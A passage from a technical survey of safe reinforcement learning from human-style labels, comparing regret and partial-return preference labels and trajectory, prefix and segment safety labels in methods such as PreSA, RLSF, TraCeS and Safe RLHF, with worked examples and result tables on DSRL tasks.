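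If a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape −1, and everything else 0, the first car has a partial return of 0 and the second has −1. Labeling by partial return therefore favors the first car, which is about to crash. That car's value falls from 0 to −100, so its regret is 100. The second car starts with a value of −1, since a scrape is the best it can still achieve. It receives that −1 and ends with a value of 0, so its regret is 0. Labeling by regret favors the second car, which escaped, as most people probably would.

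Knox and colleagues collected human preferences over behavior in a grid world where a vehicle makes deliveries. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did. Reward functions learned by assuming that preferences depend on regret also led to better policies. Because the grid world was deterministic, the experiment can't show whether people favor good decisions or lucky outcomes.

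How people choose also depends on what the experimenter shows and teaches them. In one experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, some people saw each segment's partial return while choosing, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. The first two groups each followed the number they saw more closely than the control group did. Training people to choose by partial return or by regret had a similar effect. But when people trained in one grid world and then labelled segments in another, only the partial return training still had an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that regret was too tiring to apply in an unfamiliar world.

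People can learn to label segments by partial return, so synthetic labels based on it may resemble the labels that trained people give. But they are a doubtful substitute for labels from people who have only been asked which segment they prefer.

### What regret labels require

Partial return can be computed from the recorded rewards alone, but regret also requires the optimal value function V*, which is unknown for these tasks. Hejna and colleagues estimated V* by training an expert policy in the simulator for each of their six tasks until it always succeeded. They scored each segment with the formula derived above, using the expert's value estimates at the segment's start and end. To get good labels, they also had to change the simulator, for example by letting the policy see the goal.

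The estimates were still unreliable. Hejna and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the summed advantage, which would be equivalent if the expert were perfect. On the four tasks for which they show results, any two methods agreed on 44% to 74% of the preferences, while random labels would agree on about half. They chose the formula with the start and end values because it usually agreed best with the others. They did not test labels made from partial return, so their paper can't show whether regret or partial return trains better policies.

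Regret also assumes that an optimal policy takes over once the segment ends. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods learn less accurately because they often treat recorded trajectories as if an optimal policy had produced them. Its version of regret takes into account the policy that produced the behaviour. DSRL's recordings would not be enough for this because they don't identify that policy.

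### PreSA's shortcut

For each DSRL task, Gong and colleagues drew 10,000 random pairs of segments and labeled the one with the higher summed reward as preferred. However, PreSA learns in the same way as CPL, which assumes that the labels reflect regret. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and explain that computing optimal advantages would require running reinforcement learning for every task. They also argue that the advantage is just a reshaped reward that leads to the same optimal policy, especially when rewards are dense (given at nearly every step).

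Using the optimal advantage as the reward leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward. Hejna and colleagues prove this for their setting, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a similar result in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023). Under this reward, the best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward, without planning ahead.

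But two reward functions with the same optimal policy can rank segments differently, as A and B showed. Preference labels are rankings of segments, and most of DSRL's segments contain suboptimal behaviour.

The proofs also cover the opposite mismatch, where the labels reflect regret but the learner treats them as based on reward. That learner still plans ahead, so it can find the optimal policy. PreSA's labels are based on reward, but its learner doesn't plan ahead because it treats the labels as already accounting for the future.

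Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that this kind of learner fits whichever quantity produced the labels. Suppose a car can either keep going, for a reward of 2 now and 10 later, or turn round, for 0 now and 15 later. Turning round earns 3 more in total, so the optimal advantages are −3 for keeping going and 0 for turning round. A learner that treated the immediate rewards as advantages would keep going.

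The starting position causes another problem. PreSA can raise a segment's score only by making its recorded actions more likely. If a segment is preferred because the car happened to start near the goal, PreSA learns to copy its actions, even if they were clumsy.

The defence of partial return is more convincing for some rewards than for others. In CarGoal1, the car earns reward for progress towards the goal. Suppose it can earn at most 0.05 per step while facing the goal. The advantage of each step is then roughly its reward minus 0.05, so the summed advantage of a 64-step segment is roughly its partial return minus 3.2. Subtracting the same amount from every segment leaves the ranking unchanged. Partial return and summed advantage still disagree about cars that first have to turn round. They also disagree about the arrival bonus, because partial return favours a segment that includes the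 arrival over one that ends a step earlier after equally good driving.

How much this harms results on DSRL is unknown. PreSA learned many safe policies with reasonable rewards, so its labels must contain useful information. The nearest thing to evidence of harm is a test of CPL on real human preferences for a walking robot. On one dataset, CPL scored 48.3, while two methods that first learn a reward function scored 71.6 and 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels didn't fit the regret model because one person had made them using a rule planned in advance. On another dataset for the same robot, though, CPL scored within a point of the best method.

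A direct test would not take much effort. An experimenter could train experts for three or four DSRL tasks, relabel the same 10,000 pairs by regret, count how many labels change, and train PreSA on each set of labels.

### Regret under a safety limit

Regret is defined relative to an optimal policy. In a task with a cost limit, that could mean either the policy that earns the most reward regardless of cost or the one that earns the most reward within the limit. The choice between them can reverse a preference label.

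Suppose a car has 20 units of its cost budget left and a hazard lies between it and the goal. It can drive through the hazard, which incurs 12 units of cost, or go around it. The constrained value is the most reward the car can still earn within its remaining budget. The values in the table are invented.

| Segment | Reward | Cost | Unconstrained value | Unconstrained regret | Constrained value | Constrained regret |
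|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hazard | 5 | 12 | 50, then 45 | 0 | 48, then 41 | 2 |
| Round the hazard | 3 | 0 | 50, then 46 | 1 | 48, then 45 | 0 |

Going round the hazard was a mistake by the unconstrained standard, but by the constrained standard the mistake was driving through it, because the car will need that part of its budget later. The constrained value depends on the remaining budget as well as the state, so an experimenter would have to train an expert that tracks both. The labels would also change with the threshold κ.

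Gong and colleagues define the advantage using reward alone, which corresponds to the unconstrained standard. This suits an experiment on safety labels because constrained preferences would already contain information about safety, as MetaDrive's rewards do. It is a less realistic model of people, though. A driving instructor comparing two clips for progress probably assumes that drivers must obey the law, and wouldn't mark one down for not taking a shortcut across the pavement.

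### Preferences that ignore safety

PreSA uses preference labels based only on reward and learns safety from separate labels. The alternative is a single preference label based on both, but computing one from DSRL's data would again require choosing how much reward a unit of cost is worth.

Gong and colleagues compared the two approaches on their driving tasks with human labels, training PreSA on separate labels and CPL on overall preferences. PreSA drove safely in 87% of intersection drives and 83% of U-turn drives, compared with 80% and 73% for CPL. Each percentage comes from 30 drives, so the differences are two and three drives. PreSA also had more labels to learn from and a different training objective, so this is weak evidence that separate labels are better.

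Gong and colleagues tested the effect of removing preferences that favour unsafe behaviour on Bullet-Safety-Gym. They dropped every pair whose preferred segment was unsafe, including all pairs of two unsafe segments. The table gives normalized reward / normalized cost.

| Task | All pairs | Filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.19 / 0.09 | −0.08 / 5.46 |
| CarRun | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.44 / 0.00 |
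| DroneRun | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.35 / 0.46 |
| BallCircle | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 5.03 |
| CarCircle | 0.08 / 0.91 | −0.10 / 3.23 |
| DroneCircle | 0.54 / 0.72 | −0.26 / 0.03 |
| AntCircle | 0.55 / 3.78 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Average | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.05 / 1.77 |

With filtering, PreSA's average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and its average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. Gong and colleagues conclude that filtering prevents PreSA from learning safe behaviour, and that reward information matters even for unsafe trajectories. The results for individual tasks are more mixed. Reward fell on all eight tasks, but cost rose on only three, and the number of tasks with safe policies fell from seven to five. On AntCircle, where the policy had been unsafe, filtering eliminated violations but left the policy earning no useful reward.

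One possible explanation is that filtering left too little data. Gong and colleagues don't give the number of remaining pairs, but their counts of safe segments allow a rough estimate. On BallCircle at the strictest threshold, 3,374 of 20,000 segments were safe, so both segments in a random pair would be safe about 2.8% of the time. Filtering would keep these pairs, about 285 of the 10,000, as well as those in which a safe segment beat an unsafe one. The same calculation gives at least 530 pairs for DroneCircle and 3,300 for DroneRun.

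PreSA needs few pairs to earn reward. With 100 unfiltered pairs, it averaged a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 2.01 on these eight tasks. With 500 pairs, it averaged a reward of 0.43 and a cost of 1.09. A smaller dataset could therefore explain much of the increase in cost, but not the loss of nearly all the reward.

A more likely explanation is that the filter removes a particular kind of behaviour. Suppose the data contain fast, unsafe segments with a reward of 10, slow, safe ones with a reward of 4, and clumsy, unsafe ones with a reward of 1. The fast segments are preferred to both other kinds, so the filter drops every pair that contains one. The only remaining pairs of different kinds compare slow segments with clumsy ones. The learner gets no preferences for fast driving, which may involve useful skills. If the safety labels are dropped with the pairs, it also never learns that the fast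 segments were unsafe.

The filter may also have disrupted training. PreSA uses weights to balance safe segments against unsafe ones, and Gong and colleagues tested it without these weights on four of the tasks. On three, the results were very similar to those after filtering: −0.10 / 4.67 on BallRun, 0.02 / 5.49 on BallCircle and −0.24 / 0.43 on DroneCircle. In both experiments, the policies on BallRun and DroneCircle earned less than the worst recorded trajectory. This suggests that training failed, perhaps because filtering changed the proportion of safe segments while the other settings still suited the full dataset.

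Two further runs would help to separate these explanations. In the first, the experimenter would delete the same number of pairs at random to show the effect of losing data. In the second, they would filter only the preferences and keep every segment's safety label. If reward still collapsed in the second run but not in the first, the missing preferences for unsafe segments would be the likely cause.

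## Generating safety labels from recorded costs

To compute a safety label, a script adds up the recorded costs of some steps and compares the sum with a limit. The steps can be a whole trajectory, a prefix (everything from the start of the episode up to a certain step) or a segment from anywhere in the episode. This choice determines how precisely a learner can locate a violation in time. Using segments also changes which behaviour counts as unsafe.

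An invented episode helps to compare the rules. A car on CarGoal1 spends steps 301 to 310 in one hazard and steps 601 to 615 in another, and avoids hazards for the rest of the 1,000 steps. The episode's total cost is 25, and κ is 20.

### One label for the whole trajectory

A trajectory label is +1 if the total cost is at most κ and −1 otherwise, so the car's trajectory gets −1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses this label alongside preferences, and BC-Safe selects its data by the same rule. The main advantage is that the threshold needs no conversion. But the car's 975 safe steps get the same label as its 25 violating ones, and a learner can only tell them apart by comparing many trajectories.

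The label also does not record the size of a violation. Suppose one policy has a cost of 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 25 in the tenth, while another has 10 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth. Both policies get the same labels at κ = 20, but their average costs are 11.5 and 29, so only the first passes DSRL's test.

Li and colleagues argue that real costs tend to resemble the second case because one violation often leads to more. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to keep violating safety constraints for a while, so a few episodes have very high total costs. A cost model can therefore rank and classify every trajectory correctly and still underestimate the average cost.

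### Prefix labels

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) labels prefixes instead. The method learns mostly online, but Low, Gong and Kumar pretrain part of it on DSRL's recordings. They label a prefix safe if its total cost is within the threshold. Costs are never negative, so once a prefix is unsafe, every longer prefix of the same episode is unsafe too.

With a label every 20 steps, the invented car is labelled safe up to step 600 and unsafe from step 620 onwards, so it crossed the limit between steps 601 and 620. This is much more precise than a trajectory label, but 50 prefix labels contain less information than 50 independent labels would, because the labels can switch from safe to unsafe only once. The switch can happen at any of the 50 checkpoints or not at all, so only 51 label sequences are possible.

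The labels switch where the car ran out of budget, which may not be where it drove worst. The first hazard used half the budget, but the labels up to step 600 would be the same if the car had missed it. The labels after step 620 are also uninformative, because they would be unsafe however well the car drove from then on.

Low and colleagues label a prefix every 20 steps on their longer tasks and every 5 steps on the short Run tasks. To test the effect of this spacing, they also tried 40 and 100 steps on four tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories and a cost limit of 25. On Walker2d, the policy's average cost rose from 22.6 at 20 steps to 29.6 at 40 and 28.0 at 100. On Ant, it fell slightly, from 16.3 to 14.3 at 40 steps and 14.0 at 100.

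Another test used 5,000 trajectories with a single label at the end of each episode. The average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 50.8 on HalfCheetah, although the HalfCheetah runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 51.6. Information about timing seems to matter a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

### Segment labels

The strictest rule labels a segment unsafe if it contains any violation. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, chose this rule because they expected people to be less consistent if they had to count unsafe states or use their own judgment. The rule doesn't involve κ, and it works for segments of any length.

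The weakness of labelling whole segments is that one violating step marks the entire segment as "unsafe". In a segment of 64 steps, up to 63 harmless steps can share that label. Chirra and colleagues prove that their method will misclassify a safe state if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If a car passes a junction 100 times, and 70 of those passes fall in segments where it later hits something, the method would learn that the junction itself is unsafe. More data or shorter segments should reduce such errors, but only single-step segments are sure to eliminate them.

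Single-step labels also cause a problem in synthetic experiments where costs are 0 or 1, because labeling every step reveals the recorded costs that the experimenter meant to hide.

Chirra and colleagues labeled single steps for the Goal, Push and driving tasks and whole episodes for the others. The obstacles in Goal and Push are small, and the robot touches them only briefly. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labeled unsafe. For example, if each step has an independent 2% chance of a violation, about 27% of 64-step segments are free of violations, but practically no 1,000-step episodes are.

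### PreSA's share of the budget

Gong and colleagues allow some violations in a segment. For PreSA, they scale the threshold to the segment's length, so a segment of k steps from a T-step episode is safe if

cost of the segment ≤ κ · k / T

With k = 64 and T = 1,000, a segment gets 6.4% of the episode's budget. If costs are 0 or 1, the maximum number of violations it may contain is that share rounded down to a whole number.

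| κ | Segment limit | Violations allowed in a segment | Same rate over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 1 | 15.6 |
| 40 | 2.56 | 2 | 31.3 |
| 80 | 5.12 | 5 | 78.1 |

At κ = 10, the rule labels a segment unsafe if it contains any violation, although a whole episode may contain ten. This is the strictest threshold for MetaDrive, where a collision has a cost of 1 by default. A segment with a single one-step collision is therefore unsafe at κ = 10 but safe at κ = 20. Because of rounding, every whole-number κ from 16 to 31 allows one violation per segment and produces the same labels.

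The segment length k matters just as much, because an experiment that varies k also changes the definition of safety. At κ = 20, a 32-step segment has a limit of 0.64 and allows no violations, while a 128-step segment has a limit of 2.56 and allows two.

The next table applies the rules to the invented car.

| Steps covered | Cost | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 (trajectory) | 25 | Unsafe |
| 1–600 (prefix) | 10 | Safe |
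| 1–620 (prefix) | 25 | Unsafe |
| 290–353 (segment) | 10 | Unsafe under both segment rules |
| 537–600 (segment) | 0 | Safe under both |
| 538–601 (segment) | 1 | Unsafe if no violation is allowed, safe under PreSA's rule |
| 616–679 (segment) | 0 | Safe under both |

### Whose episode length?

Gong and colleagues describe T as the "maximum trajectory length in each domain". Elsewhere in the paper, "domain" means a whole suite, such as Bullet-Safety-Gym. The longest episodes in that suite last 500 steps, but BallRun's last only 100, so the limit for a 64-step BallRun segment differs greatly depending on whether T is set for the suite or for the task.

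| κ | Limit if T = 100 (BallRun's own length) | Limit if T = 500 (longest in the suite) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 2.56 |
| 40 | 25.6 | 5.12 |

With κ = 20, a segment with eight violations would be safe under the first reading and unsafe under the second.

The published label counts can be used to check which reading is right. If T were 500, a safe segment at κ = 40 could contain at most five violations. A BallRun trajectory that is over the limit has at least 41 violations in its 100 steps. A 64-step segment leaves out 36 steps, so even if all of those were violations, the segment would still contain at least five. Over-limit trajectories could therefore produce almost no safe segments, and the share of safe segments couldn't be much higher than the share of safe trajectories. Seo and colleagues found that 34% of BallRun's trajectories had a cost below 40. Gong and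 colleagues counted 8,010 safe segments out of 20,000, or 40%.

This suggests that they didn't use T = 500 for BallRun, despite the wording. The argument assumes they sampled evenly from all trajectories, and it doesn't prove that T was exactly 100. Someone reproducing the labels should look for the value in the code or try to match the published counts.

The choice of T also matters when episodes end early. In MetaDrive, an episode can last up to 1,000 steps, but a car might arrive after 300. If it has 20 violations spread evenly over those 300 steps, its total is within the limit of κ = 20. But each 64-step segment contains about four violations, so with T = 1,000 every segment is labeled unsafe.

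### Does meeting the segment limits guarantee a safe episode?

Gong and colleagues write that a policy which satisfies the segment limits is guaranteed to satisfy the trajectory limit too. This is true if every segment in a full division of the episode complies. Divide T steps into T/k segments that don't overlap, each with a cost of at most κk/T. The total is then at most

(T/k) · (κk/T) = κ

If k doesn't divide T evenly, the remaining steps need their own limit. Fifteen 64-step segments cover 960 of 1,000 steps, and at κ = 20 the last 40 steps have a limit of 0.8. If T is the length of the longest episode in the suite, the guarantee still holds for shorter tasks, but the limits are stricter than necessary. With T = 500, a 100-step BallRun episode could use only a fifth of its budget.

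A policy can exceed its cost limit even when most of its segments are safe. Suppose 90% of a policy's segments contain no violations and the other 10% consist entirely of violations. The policy then violates the constraint on 100 of every 1,000 steps, five times a limit of 20 per 1,000 steps.

The converse of the guarantee also fails, because a safe episode can contain unsafe segments. If a car's only violations are ten steps in a row, its total of 10 is half the episode limit of 20. But any 64-step segment that includes at least two of those steps exceeds the segment limit of 1.28, so 71 of the episode's 937 segments are unsafe. An unsafe episode can also consist mostly of safe segments. If a car's only violations are 100 steps in a row, 776 of the 937 segments (83%) are safe.

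The proportional rule suits costs that arrive at a steady rate, but the cascades that Li and colleagues describe produce bursts of cost. In DSRL's data, segment labels can be either more lenient or stricter than trajectory labels. On BallRun at κ = 40, 34% of trajectories and 40% of segments are safe. On DroneCircle, 38% of trajectories and 29% of segments are safe.

Training on the labels doesn't ensure that the segments of a new episode will comply either. PreSA constrains how well the policy separates safe from unsafe segments, on average, in the recorded data. Gong and colleagues prove a bound on how much this average can change on new segments, and conclude that a policy that is safe by this measure will very probably remain safe when it runs. But the proof assumes that the new segments come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and a new policy produces its own distribution.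 The proof also assumes that the segments are independent, but taking 20,000 segments from BallCircle's 886 trajectories means taking about 23 from each, so many must overlap.

PreSA's results confirm that the guarantee doesn't carry over to trained policies. On HopperVelocity, for example, its average cost was 5.89 times the limit.

### Segments that end too soon

The segment from step 537 to step 600 in the invented episode has a cost of 0 and is labeled safe under both rules, although the car enters a hazard on the next step. Statisticians call this censoring, because the observation stops before the event occurs. The steering that took the car into the hazard gets a safe label, so a learner will be trained to make it more likely.

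Suppose that from step 591 onwards the car can no longer avoid the hazard. Ten of the possible 64-step segments end between steps 591 and 600. Each includes at least part of the unavoidable approach, yet has a cost of 0. As in the example of the car and the wall, a person would probably object to a clip that stops just short of a crash.

Where a segment starts can also make its label misleading. A segment that begins at step 605 includes the car's last 11 steps in the second hazard, so it is labeled unsafe. If the car was leaving by the shortest route, this label will discourage the learner from doing what it should do after entering a hazard.

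Censoring affects prefix labels less. The prefix that ends at step 600 is also labelled safe, but "not yet violated" describes it correctly, and the label at step 620 shows that a violation followed. A trajectory label covers the whole episode. In Chirra and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator sees the whole trajectory before labelling its segments, which would give a person the missing context, but a script that adds up the costs inside a segment does not use it.

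A comparison of two versions of behaviour cloning suggests that these problems matter. BC-Safe imitates safe trajectories, while a baseline that Gong and colleagues call BC-Safe-Seg imitates safe segments. The table gives the average normalized cost and the number of safe tasks.

| Tasks | BC-Safe | BC-Safe-Seg |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 0.75, safe on 17 | 1.34, safe on 10 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.82, safe on 6 | 2.11, safe on 2 |
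| MetaDrive (9) | 0.58, safe on 8 | 0.17, safe on 9 |

On DroneRun, imitating segments instead of trajectories raised the cost from 0.74 to 5.97 times the limit. Censoring is a likely reason, because BC-Safe-Seg also learns from the violation-free segments of unsafe episodes, including those that lead up to a violation. The two baselines also train on different amounts of data, so the labelling unit may not explain the whole difference. The result is the opposite on MetaDrive, perhaps because its segment limit is so strict.

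An experimenter can reduce censoring by looking ahead, since the dataset contains the steps that follow each segment. For example, the script could mark a segment unsafe if a violation occurs within the next ten steps. A window that is too short will miss some crashes that were already unavoidable when the segment ended, while one that is too long will mark segments unsafe because of mistakes the robot made later. The robot's stopping time is a sensible window length to start with.

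### Class balance and weights

The proportional rule often produces far more unsafe segments than safe ones. The table shows how many of each task's 20,000 segments were safe at each threshold. The last two columns give PreSA's average normalized cost with and without the weights it applies to the two classes.

| Task | Safe at κ = 10 | Safe at κ = 20 | Safe at κ = 40 | Cost with weights | Cost without |
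|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 4,045 | 5,194 | 8,010 | 0.09 | 4.67 |
| BallCircle | 3,374 | 4,424 | 7,934 | 0.03 | 5.49 |
| DroneRun | 11,551 | 12,038 | 13,054 | 0.33 | 4.28 |
| DroneCircle | 4,625 | 4,988 | 5,739 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Average | | | | 0.29 | 3.72 |

At κ = 10 on BallRun, a model that labeled every segment unsafe would be 80% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model has learned the labels, and it's better to report the errors on safe and unsafe segments separately.

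Removing the weights raised the average cost on these four tasks from 0.29 to 3.72 and cut the average reward from 0.28 to 0.02. Gong and colleagues present the weights as a remedy for class imbalance, but on Bullet-Safety-Gym their settings give the safe segments a tenth of the total weight of the unsafe ones. On BallRun at κ = 10, the weights increase the imbalance from about four unsafe segments per safe one to a ratio of ten to one. On Safety-Gymnasium, their settings give the safe segments twice the total weight of the unsafe ones.

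The results on DroneRun also suggest that class imbalance isn't the main issue. Its classes are closer to equal than those of the other tasks at κ = 10, but removing the weights still raised its cost from 0.33 to 4.28. The weights made the unsafe segments count ten times as much in total as the safe ones. Without them, the safe segments counted slightly more because they are the majority.

The unweighted policy for BallRun at κ = 10 had a normalized cost of 9.4, which means 94 violations in 100 steps, more than in any recorded trajectory. On DroneCircle, the lower cost came with a collapse in reward. The experiment shows that PreSA depends heavily on its weights on these tasks, but not that equal classes would be best.

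### The threshold inside the label

A learner that receives only labels is not given the threshold κ, but the labels depend on it. Low and colleagues demonstrated this by raising κ from 25 to 50 on four tasks and computing new labels, without giving their method either value.

| Task | Average cost with labels for 25 | Average cost with labels for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.5 | 38.9 |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 47.9 |
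| AntRun | 21.4 | 43.9 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 49.9 |

The policies used most of the larger budget, so the labels conveyed the threshold quite well. However, a different threshold requires new labels. Liu and colleagues list adapting to new limits without retraining as an open problem, and note that only sequence models such as CDT, which accept a target cost, could do it effectively. A binary label can't provide such a target, since trajectories with costs of 5 and 19 are both labeled "safe" at κ = 20.

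Some labels remain valid when κ changes. A segment that was safe at κ = 20 is still safe at κ = 40, and one that was unsafe at κ = 20 is still unsafe at κ = 10. On BallRun, raising κ from 20 to 40 would require rechecking the 14,806 unsafe segments, of which 2,816 would become safe. Lowering it to 10 would require rechecking the 5,194 safe segments, of which 1,149 would become unsafe. A script can do this in seconds, but human labellers would have to rewatch thousands of clips. Their standards may also drift during labelling. Low and colleagues mention operators who become stricter over time, which would mix several thresholds in one dataset.

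Labels that mark a segment unsafe if it contains any violation don't have this problem because they don't depend on κ. Chirra and colleagues learn a cost function from such labels and then apply the threshold to it, so a new threshold requires a new policy but no new labels. This works only if the segments are short enough to show which steps were unsafe.

### Checks before training

Most of these problems are visible in the labels themselves, so an experimenter can find them before training anything.

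1. Write down k, T and the rounded limit for every task and threshold. If the limit rounds down to 0, the proportional rule is the same as forbidding any violation.
2. Decide what happens when the cost equals the limit. Low and colleagues count a cost of exactly 25 as acceptable in their formula, but their description of the experiments requires the cost to be below 25.
3. Divide some trajectories into consecutive segments and add up the segment costs. The sum should match the trajectory's recorded total, including any short remainder.
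4. Count the safe and unsafe labels at each κ, and the labels that change between thresholds. On BallRun, 3,965 labels change between κ = 10 and κ = 40, which makes it a better test of whether a learner adapts than DroneCircle, where few do.
5. Compare each segment's label with the label of the trajectory it came from. A large number of safe segments from unsafe trajectories means that the learner will be imitating parts of reckless episodes.
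6. Count the safe segments that precede a violation by fewer than 10 or 20 steps, and watch a few of them in the simulator to see whether the violation was already unavoidable.
7. When testing how well a model predicts the labels, hold out whole trajectories. If the experimenter holds out random segments instead, many of them will overlap with training segments, and the predictions will look better than they are.

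## Training on the labels: methods and results

When the recorded rewards and costs are hidden, a learner has to derive its policy from the labels. Most methods use the labels to estimate a cost for every step, then pass those estimates to an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm. These methods include Safe RLHF (from work on language models), RLSF (Chirra and colleagues), TraCeS (Low and colleagues), and PbCRL (Li and colleagues). PreSA (Gong and colleagues) instead trains the policy directly on the labels.

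Only some of these methods learn offline. The others train the policy in the simulator, usually with the simulator's true rewards and often with new labels. TraCeS and PbCRL first train their cost estimates on previously collected data, while RLSF starts without such data.

| Method | What the safety labels cover | Other information | Where the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF with CDT | Segments | Preferences | Recorded data only |
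| Safe RLHF with PPO | Trajectories | Cost comparisons, true rewards | Simulator |
| RLSF | Steps, segments or whole episodes | True rewards, κ | Simulator |
| TraCeS | Prefixes | True rewards | Simulator |
| PbCRL | Trajectories | Cost comparisons, true rewards | Simulator |
| PreSA | Segments | Reward preferences | Recorded data only |

### Safe RLHF: two models, then constrained learning

Safe RLHF trains a language model to give answers that are both helpful and harmless. People compare answers on reward and on cost, and label each one safe or unsafe. The method fits a reward model and a cost model to these judgments and runs constrained reinforcement learning using the two models in place of true rewards and costs.

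Li and colleagues write out the cost model for control tasks. Let Ĉ(τ) be the sum of the estimated costs in a trajectory. Lower cost is better, so the Bradley-Terry probability that τ₁ beats τ₂ on safety is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)]))

A safety label counts as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the threshold, whose estimated cost is fixed at 0:

P(τ is safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ(τ)))

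Training maximizes the probability of the observed comparisons and labels. Estimated costs can be negative, and 0 replaces κ. A trajectory with a total estimated cost of −2 has an 88% probability of being safe, and one with a total of +2 has the same probability of being unsafe.

Gong and colleagues argue that errors in the learned rewards and costs accumulate over long tasks. A car makes a thousand decisions in an episode, whereas a chatbot's answer can be treated as a single decision. If a cost model underestimates the cost by 0.01 at every step, its total is 10 too low after 1,000 steps, which is half of a limit of 20.

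An offline version of Safe RLHF serves as a baseline, with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) as its final stage. With the true rewards and costs, CDT is safe on 21 of the 38 DSRL tasks. With learned reward and cost models, it is safe on 12, and its average cost on Safety-Gymnasium rises from 1.06 to 1.70 times the limit. Since the final stage is the same, the learned models probably cause most of this decline.

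The cost comparisons may not have helped much. When Gong and colleagues trained the cost model on safety labels alone for two tasks, the policy's cost fell slightly on BallRun, from 1.65 to 1.52, and rose on DroneCircle, from 0.87 to 1.19.

### RLSF: each step takes its segment's label

RLSF stands for Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback. It uses no comparisons and assumes that every step is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. A segment is safe only if all its steps are. If the model gives step t a probability pₜ of being safe, then

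P(segment is safe) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

This formula is hard to fit directly when segments are long. If each of 64 steps has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.001, and values this small make training unstable.

Chirra and colleagues change the loss for unsafe segments. If pᵢ is the predicted probability that step i is safe, the correct term is 1 − p₁p₂…p_k, the probability that at least one step is unsafe. They replace it with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k), the probability that every step is unsafe. The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per step, so the problem becomes ordinary classification of single steps, where each step gets its segment's label.

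One violation marks the whole segment as unsafe, so many of the step labels are wrong. Suppose a 64-step segment contains one violation and the model gives each step a 0.99 probability of being safe. The correct loss for this segment is 0.75, but the replacement loss is 295.

The method can still work because a violating step appears only in unsafe segments, while a harmless one usually appears in both kinds. The best estimate of pₜ for a given state and action is the share of their appearances that fall in safe segments, and RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if that share is below one half. With enough correct labels, its only errors are therefore harmless steps marked as violations. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps the learned costs within the limit then also keeps the true costs within it.

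False alarms can greatly reduce return, though. With labels for single steps, RLSF earned an average return of 24.65 on PointGoal, close to the 26.16 of PPO-Lag's best run with true costs. Both stayed under the cost limit of 40. When Li and colleagues tested RLSF on a Goal task with a limit of 20, its return was 5.78 and its cost 8.20, while PPO-Lag earned 23.50 at a cost of 20.70. They attribute RLSF's caution to overestimating costs when it learns from segments. The two experiments have different limits, so they don't isolate the effect of segment length, but false alarms would produce this pattern.

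One remedy is to raise the limit by a constant to allow for the overestimate. This improved RLSF's results on CarCircle, but the right constant is unknown in advance, and too large a constant removes the guarantee.

Overestimation doesn't always hurt performance. In Low and colleagues' tests on the walking robot Walker2d, RLSF had an average cost of 0.3 and a reward of 2,798, while TraCeS had a cost of 24.1 and a reward of 2,211. However, RLSF had access to the limit and used 15,227 labelled trajectories, compared with 5,735 for TraCeS.

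A method that learns a cost function, rather than only a policy, can also reuse that function to train another robot. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with the Point robot and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, without new labels. On the Goal task, Doggo achieved a reward of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when it trained on the true costs.

### TraCeS: dividing the blame for a violation

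TraCeS estimates Pₜ, the probability that an episode has not yet violated the constraint by step t. Each step gets a credit, which is the factor by which it changes this probability:

qₜ = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁, so that P_T = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

The model keeps every credit between 0 and 1, so Pₜ can't increase over time, just as a prefix label can't switch from unsafe back to safe. Suppose five steps have credits of 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.2. The probability of no violation is their product, 0.1, and the fifth step gets most of the blame, while the third gets some.

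Training compares Pₜ with the label of each prefix. Unlike RLSF, it keeps the correct likelihood for unsafe labels, and it sets a minimum value for each credit to keep the calculation stable.

The same action can receive different credit in different episodes, because a violation matters more when the budget is nearly used up. The estimator therefore keeps a short numerical summary of the episode so far. The policy takes this summary as input, so part of the estimator must keep running after training.

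Low and colleagues require at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable. Standard safe-learning algorithms work with sums of costs, so TraCeS takes logarithms. The cost of a step becomes −ln qₜ and the budget becomes −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The average total must stay within this budget:

E[−ln q₁ − … − ln q_T] ≤ 0.105

A policy that meets this condition also has an average P_T of at least 0.9, because the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). If the estimator is accurate, at least 90% of the policy's episodes are acceptable.

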